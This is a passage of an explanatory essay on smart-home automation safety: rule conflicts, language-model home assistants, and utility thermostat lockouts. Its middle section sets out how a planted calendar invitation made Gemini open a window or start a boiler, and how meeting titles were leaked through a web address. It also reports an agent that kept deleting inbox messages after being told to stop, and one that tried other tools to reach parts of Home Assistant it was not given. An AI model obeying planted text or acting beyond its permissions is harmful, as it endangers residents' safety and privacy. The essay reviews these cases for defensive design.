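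People often confuse events, which happen at an instant, with states, which last. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, found that people interpreted the two inconsistently. According to Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, people who do not program still often misread events. Suppose a rule opens the family's window when the room is hot, and a resident closes it by hand at 29 degrees. If the rule's trigger is "if the temperature passes 28", the event has already happened, so the window stays closed until the room cools and warms up again. If the trigger is "while the temperature is above 28", the state still holds, so the hub may reopen the window at once and cancel the resident's override.

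Rule checkers still need human judgement. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 447 people to state safety properties and find faulty patterns in rules. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote a suitable property, but in others nobody did. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that checkers flag. A warning should therefore describe the result ("the window can open while you are away") and let the householder decide whether it is a problem. A step-by-step simulation can also help. The tool in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) combined one with warnings and helped people find and understand problems, although the study had only 15 participants.

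### Language models as authors, checkers and residents

Language models can turn a householder's description into a rule, but even the best model on SMH-Bench often failed at tasks that required an automation. Rules written by a model therefore need at least as much checking as rules written by people.

One design limits the model's role in that checking. *SHACR* (Marghalani and Aljoby, 2026) represents devices, rules and physical effects as a graph, a network that links a heater, for example, to the temperature of its room. A conventional search of the graph finds the conflicts, so detection does not depend on how a model interprets the rules' wording. The language model works within limits set by the graph, in a cycle that explains each conflict, repairs it and validates the repair. The researchers tested SHACR on 203 rules across 70 apartments in one building. That is about three rules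 per apartment, whereas the one-in-five fault rate among IFTTT authors was for those with ten or more rules, so the test provides little evidence about heavily automated homes.

Householders can also ask a general-purpose model to check their home automation setup. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to look for abandoned devices, confusing names and errors in his automations. He found the results much better than he had expected, but an account of one home cannot show how many faults the model missed. The connection also let Claude turn devices on and off and change the air conditioning, although an audit only requires reading the setup. Of the 396 readers who answered the article's poll, 35% said they would allow an AI model read-only access with safeguards and 30% said they would give it full access.

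In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) instead used language models to play the residents. They simulated one room with seven devices and used real weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model received the time, the conditions in the room and the state of the devices, and chose new settings. The program checked ten properties every minute, such as whether the window was closed when nobody was home. Violations were rare without the model, and six of the properties were never violated, but all ten were violated more often when the model was added.

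This supports testing rules against people who intervene, but it does not show how often real residents would cause violations. The study did not compare the models' choices with those of real people, and the models, from the Vicuna and Llama 2 families, are several years old. Some violations may also have come from confusing instructions. In the example prompt, 1 meant "on" for most devices but "closed" for the window, and the property about closing the window was among the three the models seemed most likely to break. A sample answer in the prompt also described the same room as being at both 0 and 16 degrees.

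### Would a fixed order of priority solve the problem?

A simpler remedy would be to rank the rules, for example by putting fire safety above security and security above comfort. This works well when two rules send opposite commands to one device at the same time. If smoke triggers a rule that unlocks the front door just as the 11 pm rule locks it, the smoke rule should take priority, and a householder can decide that in advance. Ranking can also fix some timing problems. In one IFTTT example, a user's arrival in an area both armed an alarm and turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, which cut the connection that the alarm rule needed. Running the alarm rule first would have solved this.

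But ranking would not have protected the family in the example. The heater, the window and the alarm each received only one command, so there were no conflicting commands to rank. The same is true of another pair of applets that Wang and colleagues found. One armed an alarm every day from 10 am until the owner's phone connected to the home Wi-Fi, and the other turned off the Wi-Fi at 9:55. The alarm could arm itself while the owner was at home, whichever rule ranked higher. Ranking doesn't stop the flickering lamps either, because the two lighting rules act one after the other.

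A high rank also makes a false trigger more dangerous. If a fake smoke event, like the fake carbon monoxide event on SmartThings, could unlock the front door and outrank every security rule, a burglar would have a reason to send one. A ranking applies only within one hub, so it cannot coordinate machines with different owners or stop thousands of heaters from starting at the same time.

The idea works better if the highest ranks include standing prohibitions, such as "no rule may open the window while nobody is home". That would have kept the family's window closed, although the heater would still have needed its own temperature limit. Such a prohibition is a safety property enforced at run time. Someone still has to think of it, but a checker can help by showing which harmful states the system can still reach under the current prohibitions.

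This order should also include the resident's own commands. The prohibition above restricts only rules, so a person can still open the window by hand. If a resident closes the window on a hot day, that command should outrank the window rule for a set time or until the resident cancels it.

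## Language-model assistants that control a home

A hub can rank a resident's commands above its automatic rules only if it can identify which commands came from the resident. This is difficult when a language-model assistant passes commands on, because the assistant also reads text written by other people. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open a window or start a boiler in the recipient's home.

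### How an invitation opened a window

The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant. Google Calendar added the invitation to the victim's calendar like any other. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and it read the event titles. When the victim then replied with an ordinary word such as "thanks", Gemini told Google Home to open the window. The researchers ran the attack on their own accounts and devices.

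In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material an assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as if its user had written it. This works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the calendar entries as one stream of text. The model has to judge which parts are instructions from their wording and layout, and a stranger can imitate both. Gemini then acted with its owner's permissions. Google Home received a command from an authenticated assistant that was allowed to open the window, so both the authentication and permission checks passed. On SmartThings, by contrast, an attacker first had to steal an app's access token or get a malicious app installed.

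Google had tried to prevent one agent from triggering another in this way. Gemini had several specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, and only a central model could launch them. Each agent's working text stayed private, but its output, including the planted instructions, went back to the central model. An agent that could not control the window could therefore cause another agent to open it.

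The owner can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner has responded. The stricter settings give little protection against a former friend, a colleague or a spouse, who may be a known sender and may know which devices are in the home.

### How serious the risk was

Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 attack scenarios. Besides operating the window, the boiler and the lights, Gemini could delete appointments, read abuse aloud, reveal email subject lines or start a Zoom call that showed the victim on camera. The researchers rated the scenarios by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated an attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They calculated its likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, which covered the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation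 required, how often an opportunity arose, and how much the victim had to do.

Opening the window received the highest impact rating, "critical", because somebody could photograph the resident through it. The risk of a burglar climbing in was rated one level lower, as "severe", and starting the boiler was rated "moderate". Almost all the attacks were rated equally likely, because each required a laptop, ordinary computing skills, an email address and less than a day's work. Their scores average 2.5, or "very likely". Combining impact and likelihood made opening the window a critical risk and starting the boiler a high one.

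The paper states that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but its own list puts 10 of 14, or 71%, in that range. The likelihood scores measure how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google responded by handling suspicious links more strictly, adding classifiers to detect planted instructions, and requiring the user's confirmation for more of the sensitive operations, including device control. It reran the original attacks with many variations in its own tests and reported that the defences held.

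The researchers rated the risks again, assuming defences they had proposed, such as comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. They found no risk above medium. The window attack fell from critical to medium and the boiler attack from high to low. This second rating did not test Google's fixes. The researchers judged that, against their proposed defences, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, expertise in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

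Those judgements lower the average likelihood from 2.5 to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band. The score for opportunity is already at its maximum, but one more point on any of the other five scores would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the window to a high risk. The reduction is weak evidence because the same three people produced both sets of ratings, and the second set rests on assumptions about attackers. The demonstration is much stronger evidence because it worked on a product that people were using.

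### Opening the home to outside agents

In 2026 Google began to let other companies' agents control devices too. Digital Trends describes the interface, Google Home MCP, which is based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to find and use other services' tools. Compatible agents include Anthropic's Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's own Antigravity. They can operate devices connected to Google Home, search device and camera history, look for patterns across devices, build dashboards and talk through the home's speakers. Google suggests asking them what happened while everyone was out, or how many loads of laundry the household did in a week.

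The interface is in early access for American subscribers to a $20-a-month plan. Setting it up requires a Google Cloud project, which will put off many households. Google warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behavior".

One of the built-in limits prevents outside agents from unlocking connected doors, although residents can unlock them by voice. Google's March 2026 policies for companies that connect devices to Google Home require a second check before a command makes a home less secure, for example by unlocking a door, turning off a camera or disabling an alarm. The check can be a PIN or a confirmation on a locked phone. For devices connected through the cloud, the manufacturer may let the user switch the check off once it has been set up.

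An agent that is banned from unlocking doors could still let a burglar in by opening a motorised window. In a home with the window rule from the previous section, the agent could open one by running the heater.

Agents can also do harm by leaking information. The recorded history of a front door and a few motion sensors shows when a house is usually empty. In one of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues, Gemini put the titles of the victim's meetings into a web address and opened it, which sent them to the attacker's server. An agent that reads its owner's email, opens web pages and searches the home's history could reveal when the family is away in the same way.

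Cameras record people who never chose to use the agent. Google already forbids doorbell services from logging who is at the door without that person's express consent. This consent matters more when an agent can search camera history, because it can gather a visitor's appearances over several weeks in response to one question.

### Why a limit outside the model is different

Telling the model never to unlock the door may not protect it, because that instruction is only part of the model's input, alongside the user's request and any text a stranger has planted. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

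When a limit is built into the hub, ordinary code checks each command from the model against a list and blocks "unlock". The limit holds even if a planted sentence causes the model to issue that command, because the code processes only the command. It also stops a command that the model issues by mistake. Google has a further reason to enforce its ban this way, since it does not write the instructions that other companies give their agents.

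*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* reports a small test in which the paper's agent was asked to reach parts of Home Assistant that its tools did not cover. The agent never gained access, but it tried to get the information with the tools it had. A limit therefore has to cover every tool that could produce the forbidden result.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in simulation, with a separate layer of software between an agent and a robot arm on a moving base. The layer checked each request against permissions, forbidden zones, and limits on speed and force. In 1,000 trials it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and rejected no legitimate ones, and each check took less than a millionth of a second. The perfect record on legitimate actions depended on the simulation's clear boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, which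 few homes have.

The layer could also change a request instead of refusing it, for example by letting the arm move at a lower speed. This would suit a heater. If an assistant requests 35 degrees, the hub can set the heater to 23 and report the change, which keeps the family warm and safe.

A device needs monitoring while it carries out a command, as well as a check before it starts, because conditions can change. A motorised window that was safe to close when the command arrived may have a child's hand in it two seconds later, and only a sensor on the window can respond in time. Two simpler systems in the comparison stopped as many unauthorised actions as the full layer but detected none of the problems that arose once the arm was moving. The full layer detected 61.3% of those problems, but only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. These figures are of little use for predicting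 how real sensors would perform, because the researchers had set the probability that the simulated monitor would notice a problem.

An outside limit also depends on correctly identifying what each command does. A lock is easy to recognise, but a heater plugged into a smart socket may appear to the hub as a socket. Google gives the example of a space heater that its maker has registered as a dimmable light. Google may remove such a product, but until it does, a limit on heaters would not apply to it.

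Language models can help sort tools by their effects, but they make mistakes. Yan had one read the names and descriptions of 120 tools and assign them to plain categories such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concluded that the sorting was too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. A household has few dangerous devices, so it would be safer for a person to confirm the list of them when each device is installed.

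### Whether approval protects the user

Some actions are useful enough to allow but too risky for the assistant to take on its own. The usual solution is to ask the user for confirmation first, which was also one of Google's fixes for Gemini. How well this works depends on how people respond to the requests.

Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages, buying an airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

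One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group first set standing rules for whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

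| Who decided | Overreaching actions carried out, of 7 | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the user | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| The user's standing rules | 4.2 | 10.9 |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because people used them to postpone decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. When asked about an overreaching action, people with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on every action.

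Part of that gap is a selection effect, because participants who had chosen "never" were not asked and the questions went to more permissive people. That effect cannot explain the difference in the table, which counts all seven actions for every participant. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test why they approved more. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a household's confidence in its settings is a poor sign that they work.

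The comparison with case-by-case approval is fairly solid because it remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests, although the comparison with model review did not. Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, but the result was similar without them. The bigger limitation is that nothing real was at stake and no action involved a home device. Also, a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, even though it went beyond the task.

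People would probably look more carefully at a request to unlock their front door, but they would have to be far more careful for the question to help much. For the self-unlocking door in the first section, even one wrong "yes" in a hundred made asking worthwhile only above a probability of 0.60. At 40 in a hundred, that threshold would be 0.98, almost as high as the threshold for opening the door without asking.

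In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, a gate blocked every medium- or high-risk request that lacked human approval. Without the gate, all of those requests went through. But a program assigned the approvals at random, so no human judged the requests. The test shows that software can reliably enforce a refusal, which matters after the inbox incident, but Yan's study shows that people may never refuse.

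Standing rules can still work if they decide the matter in advance. In Yan's experiment, every action that read private information was an overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, because they could not know what the assistant would request later. The maker of a hub can choose better because it knows that hardly any household needs an agent to turn off the alarm in an empty house. It can make "never" the default, as Google has done for unlocking doors.

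When the user needs to confirm a command, code outside the model should write the question and state the exact command. If the assistant writes the question, planted text can influence the wording, and a request to open the bedroom window might appear as a request to finish reading the calendar. The user should also answer outside the conversation, such as with a button on a locked phone, because in the calendar attack a "thanks" in the conversation was enough to trigger the command.

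Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant ask for approval only when an action follows its use of outside material. It would turn up the lights as soon as a resident asked, but would need approval to operate a window after reading the calendar. This means fewer questions from an assistant that mostly controls devices. It helps less with an agent that reads email all day, because almost everything the agent does follows something a stranger wrote.

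Both papers suggest a countdown during which the user can cancel an action that is easy to reverse. This works for a lamp in an occupied room. In an empty house nobody sees the countdown, so the assistant should have to wait for an answer before opening a window there.

### Errors without an attacker

Assistants also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. *SMH-Bench*, which the appliance maker Midea developed with several universities, counts a control task as successful only if the right devices reach the right state and the others stay unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, completed 94.0% of simple control tasks when it had to look up the devices itself. At that rate, about one command would fail each day in a household that gave 20, although real commands may be easier than the test's.

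Assistants made more errors in larger homes. When the same model received a summary of the home in advance, its success rate fell from 95.3% in small apartments, which had five or six devices on average, to 83.8% in a house with 135 devices. The success rate of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. This drop matters because small models are easier to run inside the house without a cloud service, which helps protect privacy and keep the assistant working during outages. A hub could reduce the problem by showing the assistant only the devices in the rooms a request concerns, which would also follow the principle of least privilege.

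The ability to inspect the home helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of them when it had to answer from a summary, and 91.3% when it could query devices step by step. Querying step by step made some models worse at setting up automations. GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3%, and the researchers attribute such losses to errors that build up over several steps. A faulty automation is harder to notice than a lamp that fails to come on, because it may not run until the following week, and once it starts it will keep running.

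*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* tested six language models on requests that involved several devices, including some requests that were impossible to carry out. The best F1 score, which here penalizes both wrong and missing commands, was 89.9%. Scores were much lower on failures such as power cuts, cloud outages and sensors that disagreed, where no model scored above 49% and the lowest score was 33%.

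That second test had only 25 cases, with margins of error of up to about ten points. It also compared each answer with one expected set of commands, so a sensible alternative could be marked wrong, and several of the models were old or inexpensive. The researchers recommend agents that work in repeated steps for responding to failures because these did slightly better on this test than models that answered once, but the differences were within the margins of error. Even the best scores are too low to rely on an assistant to keep a home safe in a power cut. The heater needs its own temperature cut-off, and the smoke alarm has to sound whether or not a model is running.

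### What assistants add to fixed rules

Fixed rules cover only situations that somebody anticipated, but an assistant can also handle one-off requests. One task in *SMH-Bench* is to turn on the fans and air conditioners in every room with humidity above 60%, except the hallway. A householder could write a rule for this, but few would do so for a single humid afternoon. The assistant checks the sensors, selects the rooms and sends the commands.

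An assistant can also act on a complaint that no rule would match. If somebody says the dining room feels like a steamer, it can check whether the room has a fan, turn it on, or ask what the person would prefer. It can set a second air conditioner the same way as the first, and change course when the user corrects a request halfway through. In the benchmark, the best model succeeded in more than 85% of the tasks that involved vague wishes, remembered preferences or a continuing conversation, well above its results for automations.

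Much of an assistant's benefit comes from explaining what is happening in the home. It can tell a resident which windows are open, why the heating came on at night or what happened during a weekend away. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* reports that some people without technical skills give up on open-source home systems because setup and repairs require so much expertise. The study's agent could report the state of devices and write working automations from requests in ordinary language, which would spare these users part of the work.

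Most of these services require little dangerous authority. An assistant can explain why the heating came on by reading the heating history, without controlling the boiler or seeing the cameras. To make a room more comfortable, it only needs to choose a temperature within a range that the hub enforces. When it writes an automation, a rule checker and a resident can review the rule first, and the hub can then run it without the model. The rule does the same thing each time, works when the internet is down and is not exposed to malicious instructions that a stranger's invitation could contain.

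This arrangement is somewhat less convenient. A resident at work cannot ask Claude to let the plumber in, and has to unlock the door from a phone instead. That takes perhaps half a minute, which is worth it to prevent anyone from using an email to get the door unlocked.

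## Thermostats shared between householders and power companies

Householders sometimes deliberately give an outsider control of a device. In a demand response scheme, customers' devices cut or shift their electricity use when the grid is short of power, usually in return for a payment. Air conditioners suit this well because a house takes a while to warm up after the cooling stops. The household and the power company then share authority over the thermostat, much as residents can over a lock. But a household that overrides the company's setting affects people outside the home, because in a severe shortage the extra power it uses may leave less for other customers.

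### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, when it was above 90°F (32°C) outside, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home in Arvada, Colorado. The thermostat showed an "energy emergency" message, and he could not change the setting. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the power company, Xcel Energy, had locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours. Talarico's stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

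Xcel said that these customers had joined AC Rewards, a voluntary scheme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In an ordinary event, Xcel raised the temperature setting and customers could change it back. According to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022), Xcel removed that option only in "energy emergencies". It had never done so before in the scheme's six years. Xcel attributed this emergency to an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

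Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said that customers had chosen to take part and had agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Both accounts can be true, because customers had been able to cancel events for six years and had no reason to expect one they couldn't. A company that wants to keep such a rarely used power should ask customers for separate permission when they enrol and remind them of the power every summer.

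In a follow-up report, Denver7 spoke to Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley, who had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined an older Xcel scheme that switches air conditioners off and on. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said he had never signed up for AC Rewards and that no supervisor had called him back more than a week after he complained. Romine said Xcel might use its schemes more often if the heat continued, and agreed that it should tell customers more about what was happening and why. Denver7 reported no change to the lock.

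### What thermostats save when people can overrule them

Xcel's lock would have been pointless if people rarely changed an efficient setting back. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* that people often do. They recruited 1,385 volunteer households in northern and central California, in places such as malls and festivals, for two field experiments. They randomly assigned about half to receive a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, while the rest kept their old thermostats. The data covered July 2012 to December 2013.

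Only 73% of the homes assigned a smart thermostat had one installed, because some households declined and some installations failed. The researchers compared the two groups as originally assigned, since comparing homes that had a smart thermostat with all the others would have mixed the thermostat's effect with differences between keen and reluctant households. They then adjusted the difference for the missing installations. They estimated that a smart thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant.

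Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The experiments provide good evidence against the gas prediction. The electricity result is less decisive than the paper claims, because its printed standard error is consistent with anything from a 3.9% saving to a 3.7% increase in use, which includes the predicted saving.

The savings may have been so small because households often overrode their schedules. Logs from 372 of the thermostats recorded an average of 1.7 overrides per household a day, usually to a setting that used more energy. An app that lets people change the temperature from bed makes this easier. Nearly all households had programmed a schedule, most of them on the day of installation, and the average cooling setting of 78.8°F used slightly less energy than the 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends.

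The researchers randomised who got a thermostat, not who could override it, so the experiments did not prove that overrides cancelled the savings. Homes with efficient schedules used 8% to 19% less gas than the control group but showed no similar saving in electricity. Those households had chosen their own schedules and may have been frugal anyway. The researchers also had no information about the old thermostats, some of which may already have been running sensible schedules.

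Among other studies that found savings, Brandon and colleagues single out a few of better quality, with estimates of roughly 1% to 6%. The lower part of that range is compatible with their own electricity result. Manufacturers have advertised much larger savings. In 2019 ecobee claimed up to 23%, but that figure covered only heating and cooling costs and compared its thermostat with one left at a constant temperature.

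Smart thermostats may help the grid more on a few critical days than over a whole year. On 18 days when the Californian power company PG&E asked customers to save electricity, homes with smart thermostats used 4.2% less between 2 and 7 pm, or about 0.12 kW per home. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no significant effect, and Brandon and colleagues tested many subsets of their data, so the PG&E result could partly be luck. The hourly pattern suggests that households started using more power again before the peak period ended.

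Schemes that change the setting automatically seem to achieve larger cuts. In a press release about an outside evaluation, ecobee reported an average reduction of 0.65 kW per thermostat over 11 events in the summer of 2025, with more than 143,000 thermostats enrolled. This is about five times the reduction on PG&E's alert days, although the homes, weather and years differed. Customers could opt out at any time, and average participation across all event hours was 73%. The other 27% may include thermostats that were offline or already switched off, so it is not necessarily the override rate.

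Taking part in an automatic event is much easier for people than keeping frugal settings for a year. They have to put up with a few warm hours, but they don't have to do anything.

### What an override costs other people

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lock adds to the savings. If Xcel's 22,000 homes had behaved like ecobee's and householders had been free to override, a cut of 0.65 kW per home would have saved 14.3 MW. If overrides account for all of ecobee's missing participation, each home that took part cut about 0.89 kW (0.65 divided by 0.73). Locking the thermostat in every home would then have saved 19.6 MW, about 5 MW more.

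On most days, a power company can buy 5 MW at a modest price. The Spokesman-Review's *Why more Washington state utilities want to remotely control your thermostat* reports that wholesale power in the Pacific Northwest reached about $1,000 per megawatt-hour during a cold snap in January 2024, more than ten times the normal level. Even at that price, a household that overrides a 0.89 kW cut adds only about 89 cents an hour to the company's costs, which other customers eventually share. This small expense is a weak reason to prevent a household from overriding the cut to cool a bedroom.

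The calculation changes when there is no more power to buy. The grid operator then has to order rolling blackouts, disconnecting one area after another so that the whole grid doesn't fail. Without the lock, about 5,900 of Xcel's 22,000 households might override. Their extra use would equal the full demand of about 1,800 homes, assuming each draws about 2.9 kW, as control-group homes did on alert afternoons in the Californian experiments. Those 1,800 homes would lose power for refrigerators and medical equipment as well as cooling. In such a shortage, keeping 5,900 households a few degrees warmer than they would like is the lesser harm, provided that the heat endangers nobody in them.

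Xcel could have achieved the same reduction without locking thermostats by enrolling more homes. At ecobee's average participation of 73% over 11 events, about 30,100 homes that could override would save as much as 22,000 locked ones. The extra 8,100 homes would have been about 0.6% of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado. The main uncertainty is whether participation would hold up in an emergency, since emergencies tend to come on the hottest days, when people most want to override.

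### When 22,000 air conditioners restart together

The end of an event can cause a surge in demand. Suppose each of the 22,000 air conditioners draws 3 kW while running and normally runs half the time. The homes' cooling cycles are out of step, so about half of the units are on at any moment, drawing 33 MW in total. After an event, every home is warmer than its usual setting, so if the company cancels the event everywhere at once, all the air conditioners start together and draw 66 MW until the rooms have cooled. This is a coordination failure like those between rules in a single home, but no household can see or fix it alone.

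The company can lower the peak by releasing the thermostats at different times. Let $R$ be the time an air conditioner has to run without a break to cool its home again, and let $T$ be the period over which the company spreads the releases evenly. If $T$ is at least as long as $R$, then at most a fraction $R/T$ of the homes are recovering at any moment, and the peak is

$$P_{\max} = 33\ \text{MW} \times \left(1 + \frac{R}{T}\right).$$

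If recovery takes one hour, the peaks are as follows:

| Release spread over | Highest draw |
|---|---|
| No time (all at once) | 66 MW |
| 1 hour | 66 MW, but only for a moment |
| 2 hours | 49.5 MW |
| 4 hours | 41.25 MW |

The four-hour figure is the same if the company releases four groups of 5,500 homes, one group an hour. When the last group starts, its air conditioners draw 16.5 MW, while the other 16,500 homes have returned to normal and draw 24.75 MW. If the groups were released 15 minutes apart, all four would be running together after 45 minutes and would draw the full 66 MW. Staggering therefore helps only if the releases are far enough apart for the earlier groups to return to normal.

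The 3 kW and the one-hour recovery are assumptions, and the recovery time depends on the weather. On a very hot day the air conditioners might normally run 80% of the time and draw 53 MW. The jump to 66 MW would then be smaller but last longer, because each unit would have less spare capacity to catch up. The jump also grows with the number of thermostats. Under the original assumptions, ecobee's 143,000 would add about 215 MW, though spread over three regional grids.

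Staggering leaves the last homes warm for up to four hours longer. The company can rotate the order between events and always release homes with vulnerable residents first. Each thermostat should also store its release time at the start of the event, so that a lost connection doesn't leave a household in the heat or cause every home to resume cooling at once.

### Four rules for overrides

Under a free override, anyone can cancel the company's setting without penalty. According to BGR's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat*, Arizona Public Service runs its Cool Rewards scheme this way and gives participants a $50 credit. People who cannot tolerate heat are safest under this rule because they don't have to prove their need. But the company has to plan without knowing how much demand will fall, and if too many people override during a shortage, customers outside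 the scheme risk a blackout.

The company could also allow overrides but withhold a payment from customers who use them. This discourages people from overriding for a little extra comfort and compensates those who put up with the heat. At $1,000 per megawatt-hour, a four-hour override uses about $3.60 worth of extra electricity. A household that lost its whole annual payment of $25 for one override would pay about seven times that amount and have no financial reason to cooperate for the rest of the summer. A separate payment for each event avoids both problems. But any financial penalty is hardest on people with little money. Nicholas Institute's *Five Key Findings* (2026) describes households in the United States that already struggle to afford adequate cooling, and some of them might stay in a dangerously hot room to keep a few dollars. The company should therefore waive the penalty for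 medical reasons.

A limited number of overrides seems like a fair compromise because every household gets the same allowance whatever its income, but it works least well when the grid is under the most strain. Suppose there are ten events in a summer and each household may override two of them. On average, no more than 20% of households can override an event, but if everyone saves an override for the hottest day, all 22,000 can use it then. The limit can also leave a household without an override when it needs one, for example if it uses both in June and a resident falls ill in August.

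Xcel's rule, which bars overrides in declared emergencies, gives the company the most reliable cut in demand and protects other customers best. But enrolled households bear all the discomfort, and the company decides when to impose it. The company has a conflict of interest, because locking thermostats saves it money whenever wholesale power is expensive, even when a blackout is unlikely. An outside body should therefore decide what counts as an emergency. The company could be allowed to lock thermostats only while the regional grid operator has declared a shortage, and for a limited number of hours fixed in advance.

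For most events, the best choice is to let householders override the thermostat for free and pay them for each event they complete. Locking the thermostat is justified only when the alternative is a blackout, and only if people in danger can still override the lock.

### When heat is a medical danger

A room can get hotter than 79°F even when the power company holds its thermostat at 79°F. The setting determines when the air conditioner starts, but a weak unit in a sunny house may run continuously and still not keep the room that cool. This may explain some of the reports of 88°F in 2022. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, so it can end the event itself if the room becomes too hot. BGR describes a scheme in Maryland in which customers choose in advance how high the temperature may go. Such a limit should also apply during an emergency and work without an internet connection.

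A single limit will not suit everybody, because a temperature that others find unpleasant may endanger an infant or an elderly person. Xcel already registers customers who need electricity for medical reasons. Denver7's *Xcel Energy offers backup battery rebates and advanced shutoff notices* (2026) reports that these customers receive 72 hours' notice before the company cuts power to prevent wildfires, and that some qualify for up to $10,000 towards a backup battery. Xcel could use the same register to exempt homes from thermostat locks. However, the register is aimed at people who have told the company they use medical devices, so it could miss someone with a heart condition or a visiting grandchild.

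A locked thermostat should therefore have an emergency button that restores cooling at once, without a phone call or a certificate. Nunley's wait of more than a week shows why a helpline is not enough. Some people would press the button for comfort, but each false claim would use less than 1 kW, and wrongly refusing someone could kill them. The company could ask for a reason afterwards and withhold that event's payment if there was none.

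The people most at risk from a blackout also have an interest in how often others override their thermostats. A patient who depends on an electric breathing machine is safer if the neighbours' thermostats stay locked. That patient may also be unable to tolerate heat, and so needs both an exemption from the lock and a grid that keeps running.

### Colorado in 2026

Four years after the lockout, a similar complaint spread online. A Colorado woman said in a video that her thermostat was at 79°F and displayed a message that she was "not allowed" to lower it because the regional grid was stressed. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) links the case to AC Rewards. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* could not verify her account. If it is accurate, Xcel still locks customers' thermostats. Unlike Talarico,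 the woman did not complain that she had been unaware of the terms. She acknowledged that the scheme was voluntary and asked for an easier way out for households with infants or elderly people.

Power shortages are a real possibility. *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that on 20 July several power plants failed during a heat wave and the Southwest Power Pool issued a level-three alert for its western territory, meaning it had used some or all of its operating reserves. The operator lowered the alert a couple of hours later without ordering any blackouts, so a thermostat lock tied to the alert would have lasted only that long.

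Xcel also expects to be short of power in Colorado. Montalbano's *Xcel Energy wants to raise Coloradans' rates*, an advocacy newsletter critical of the company, cites Xcel's June 2026 testimony to state regulators. Xcel projected a shortfall of 527 MW in summer 2027, even after counting on demand response. It estimated a 65.5% chance of having to cut off some customers that year if it did nothing. Under the assumptions above, switching off all 22,000 air conditioners completely would save 33 MW, or about 6% of the gap. Thermostats can make a blackout smaller or less likely, but Xcel's main proposal is to keep a coal unit running and add gas turbines.

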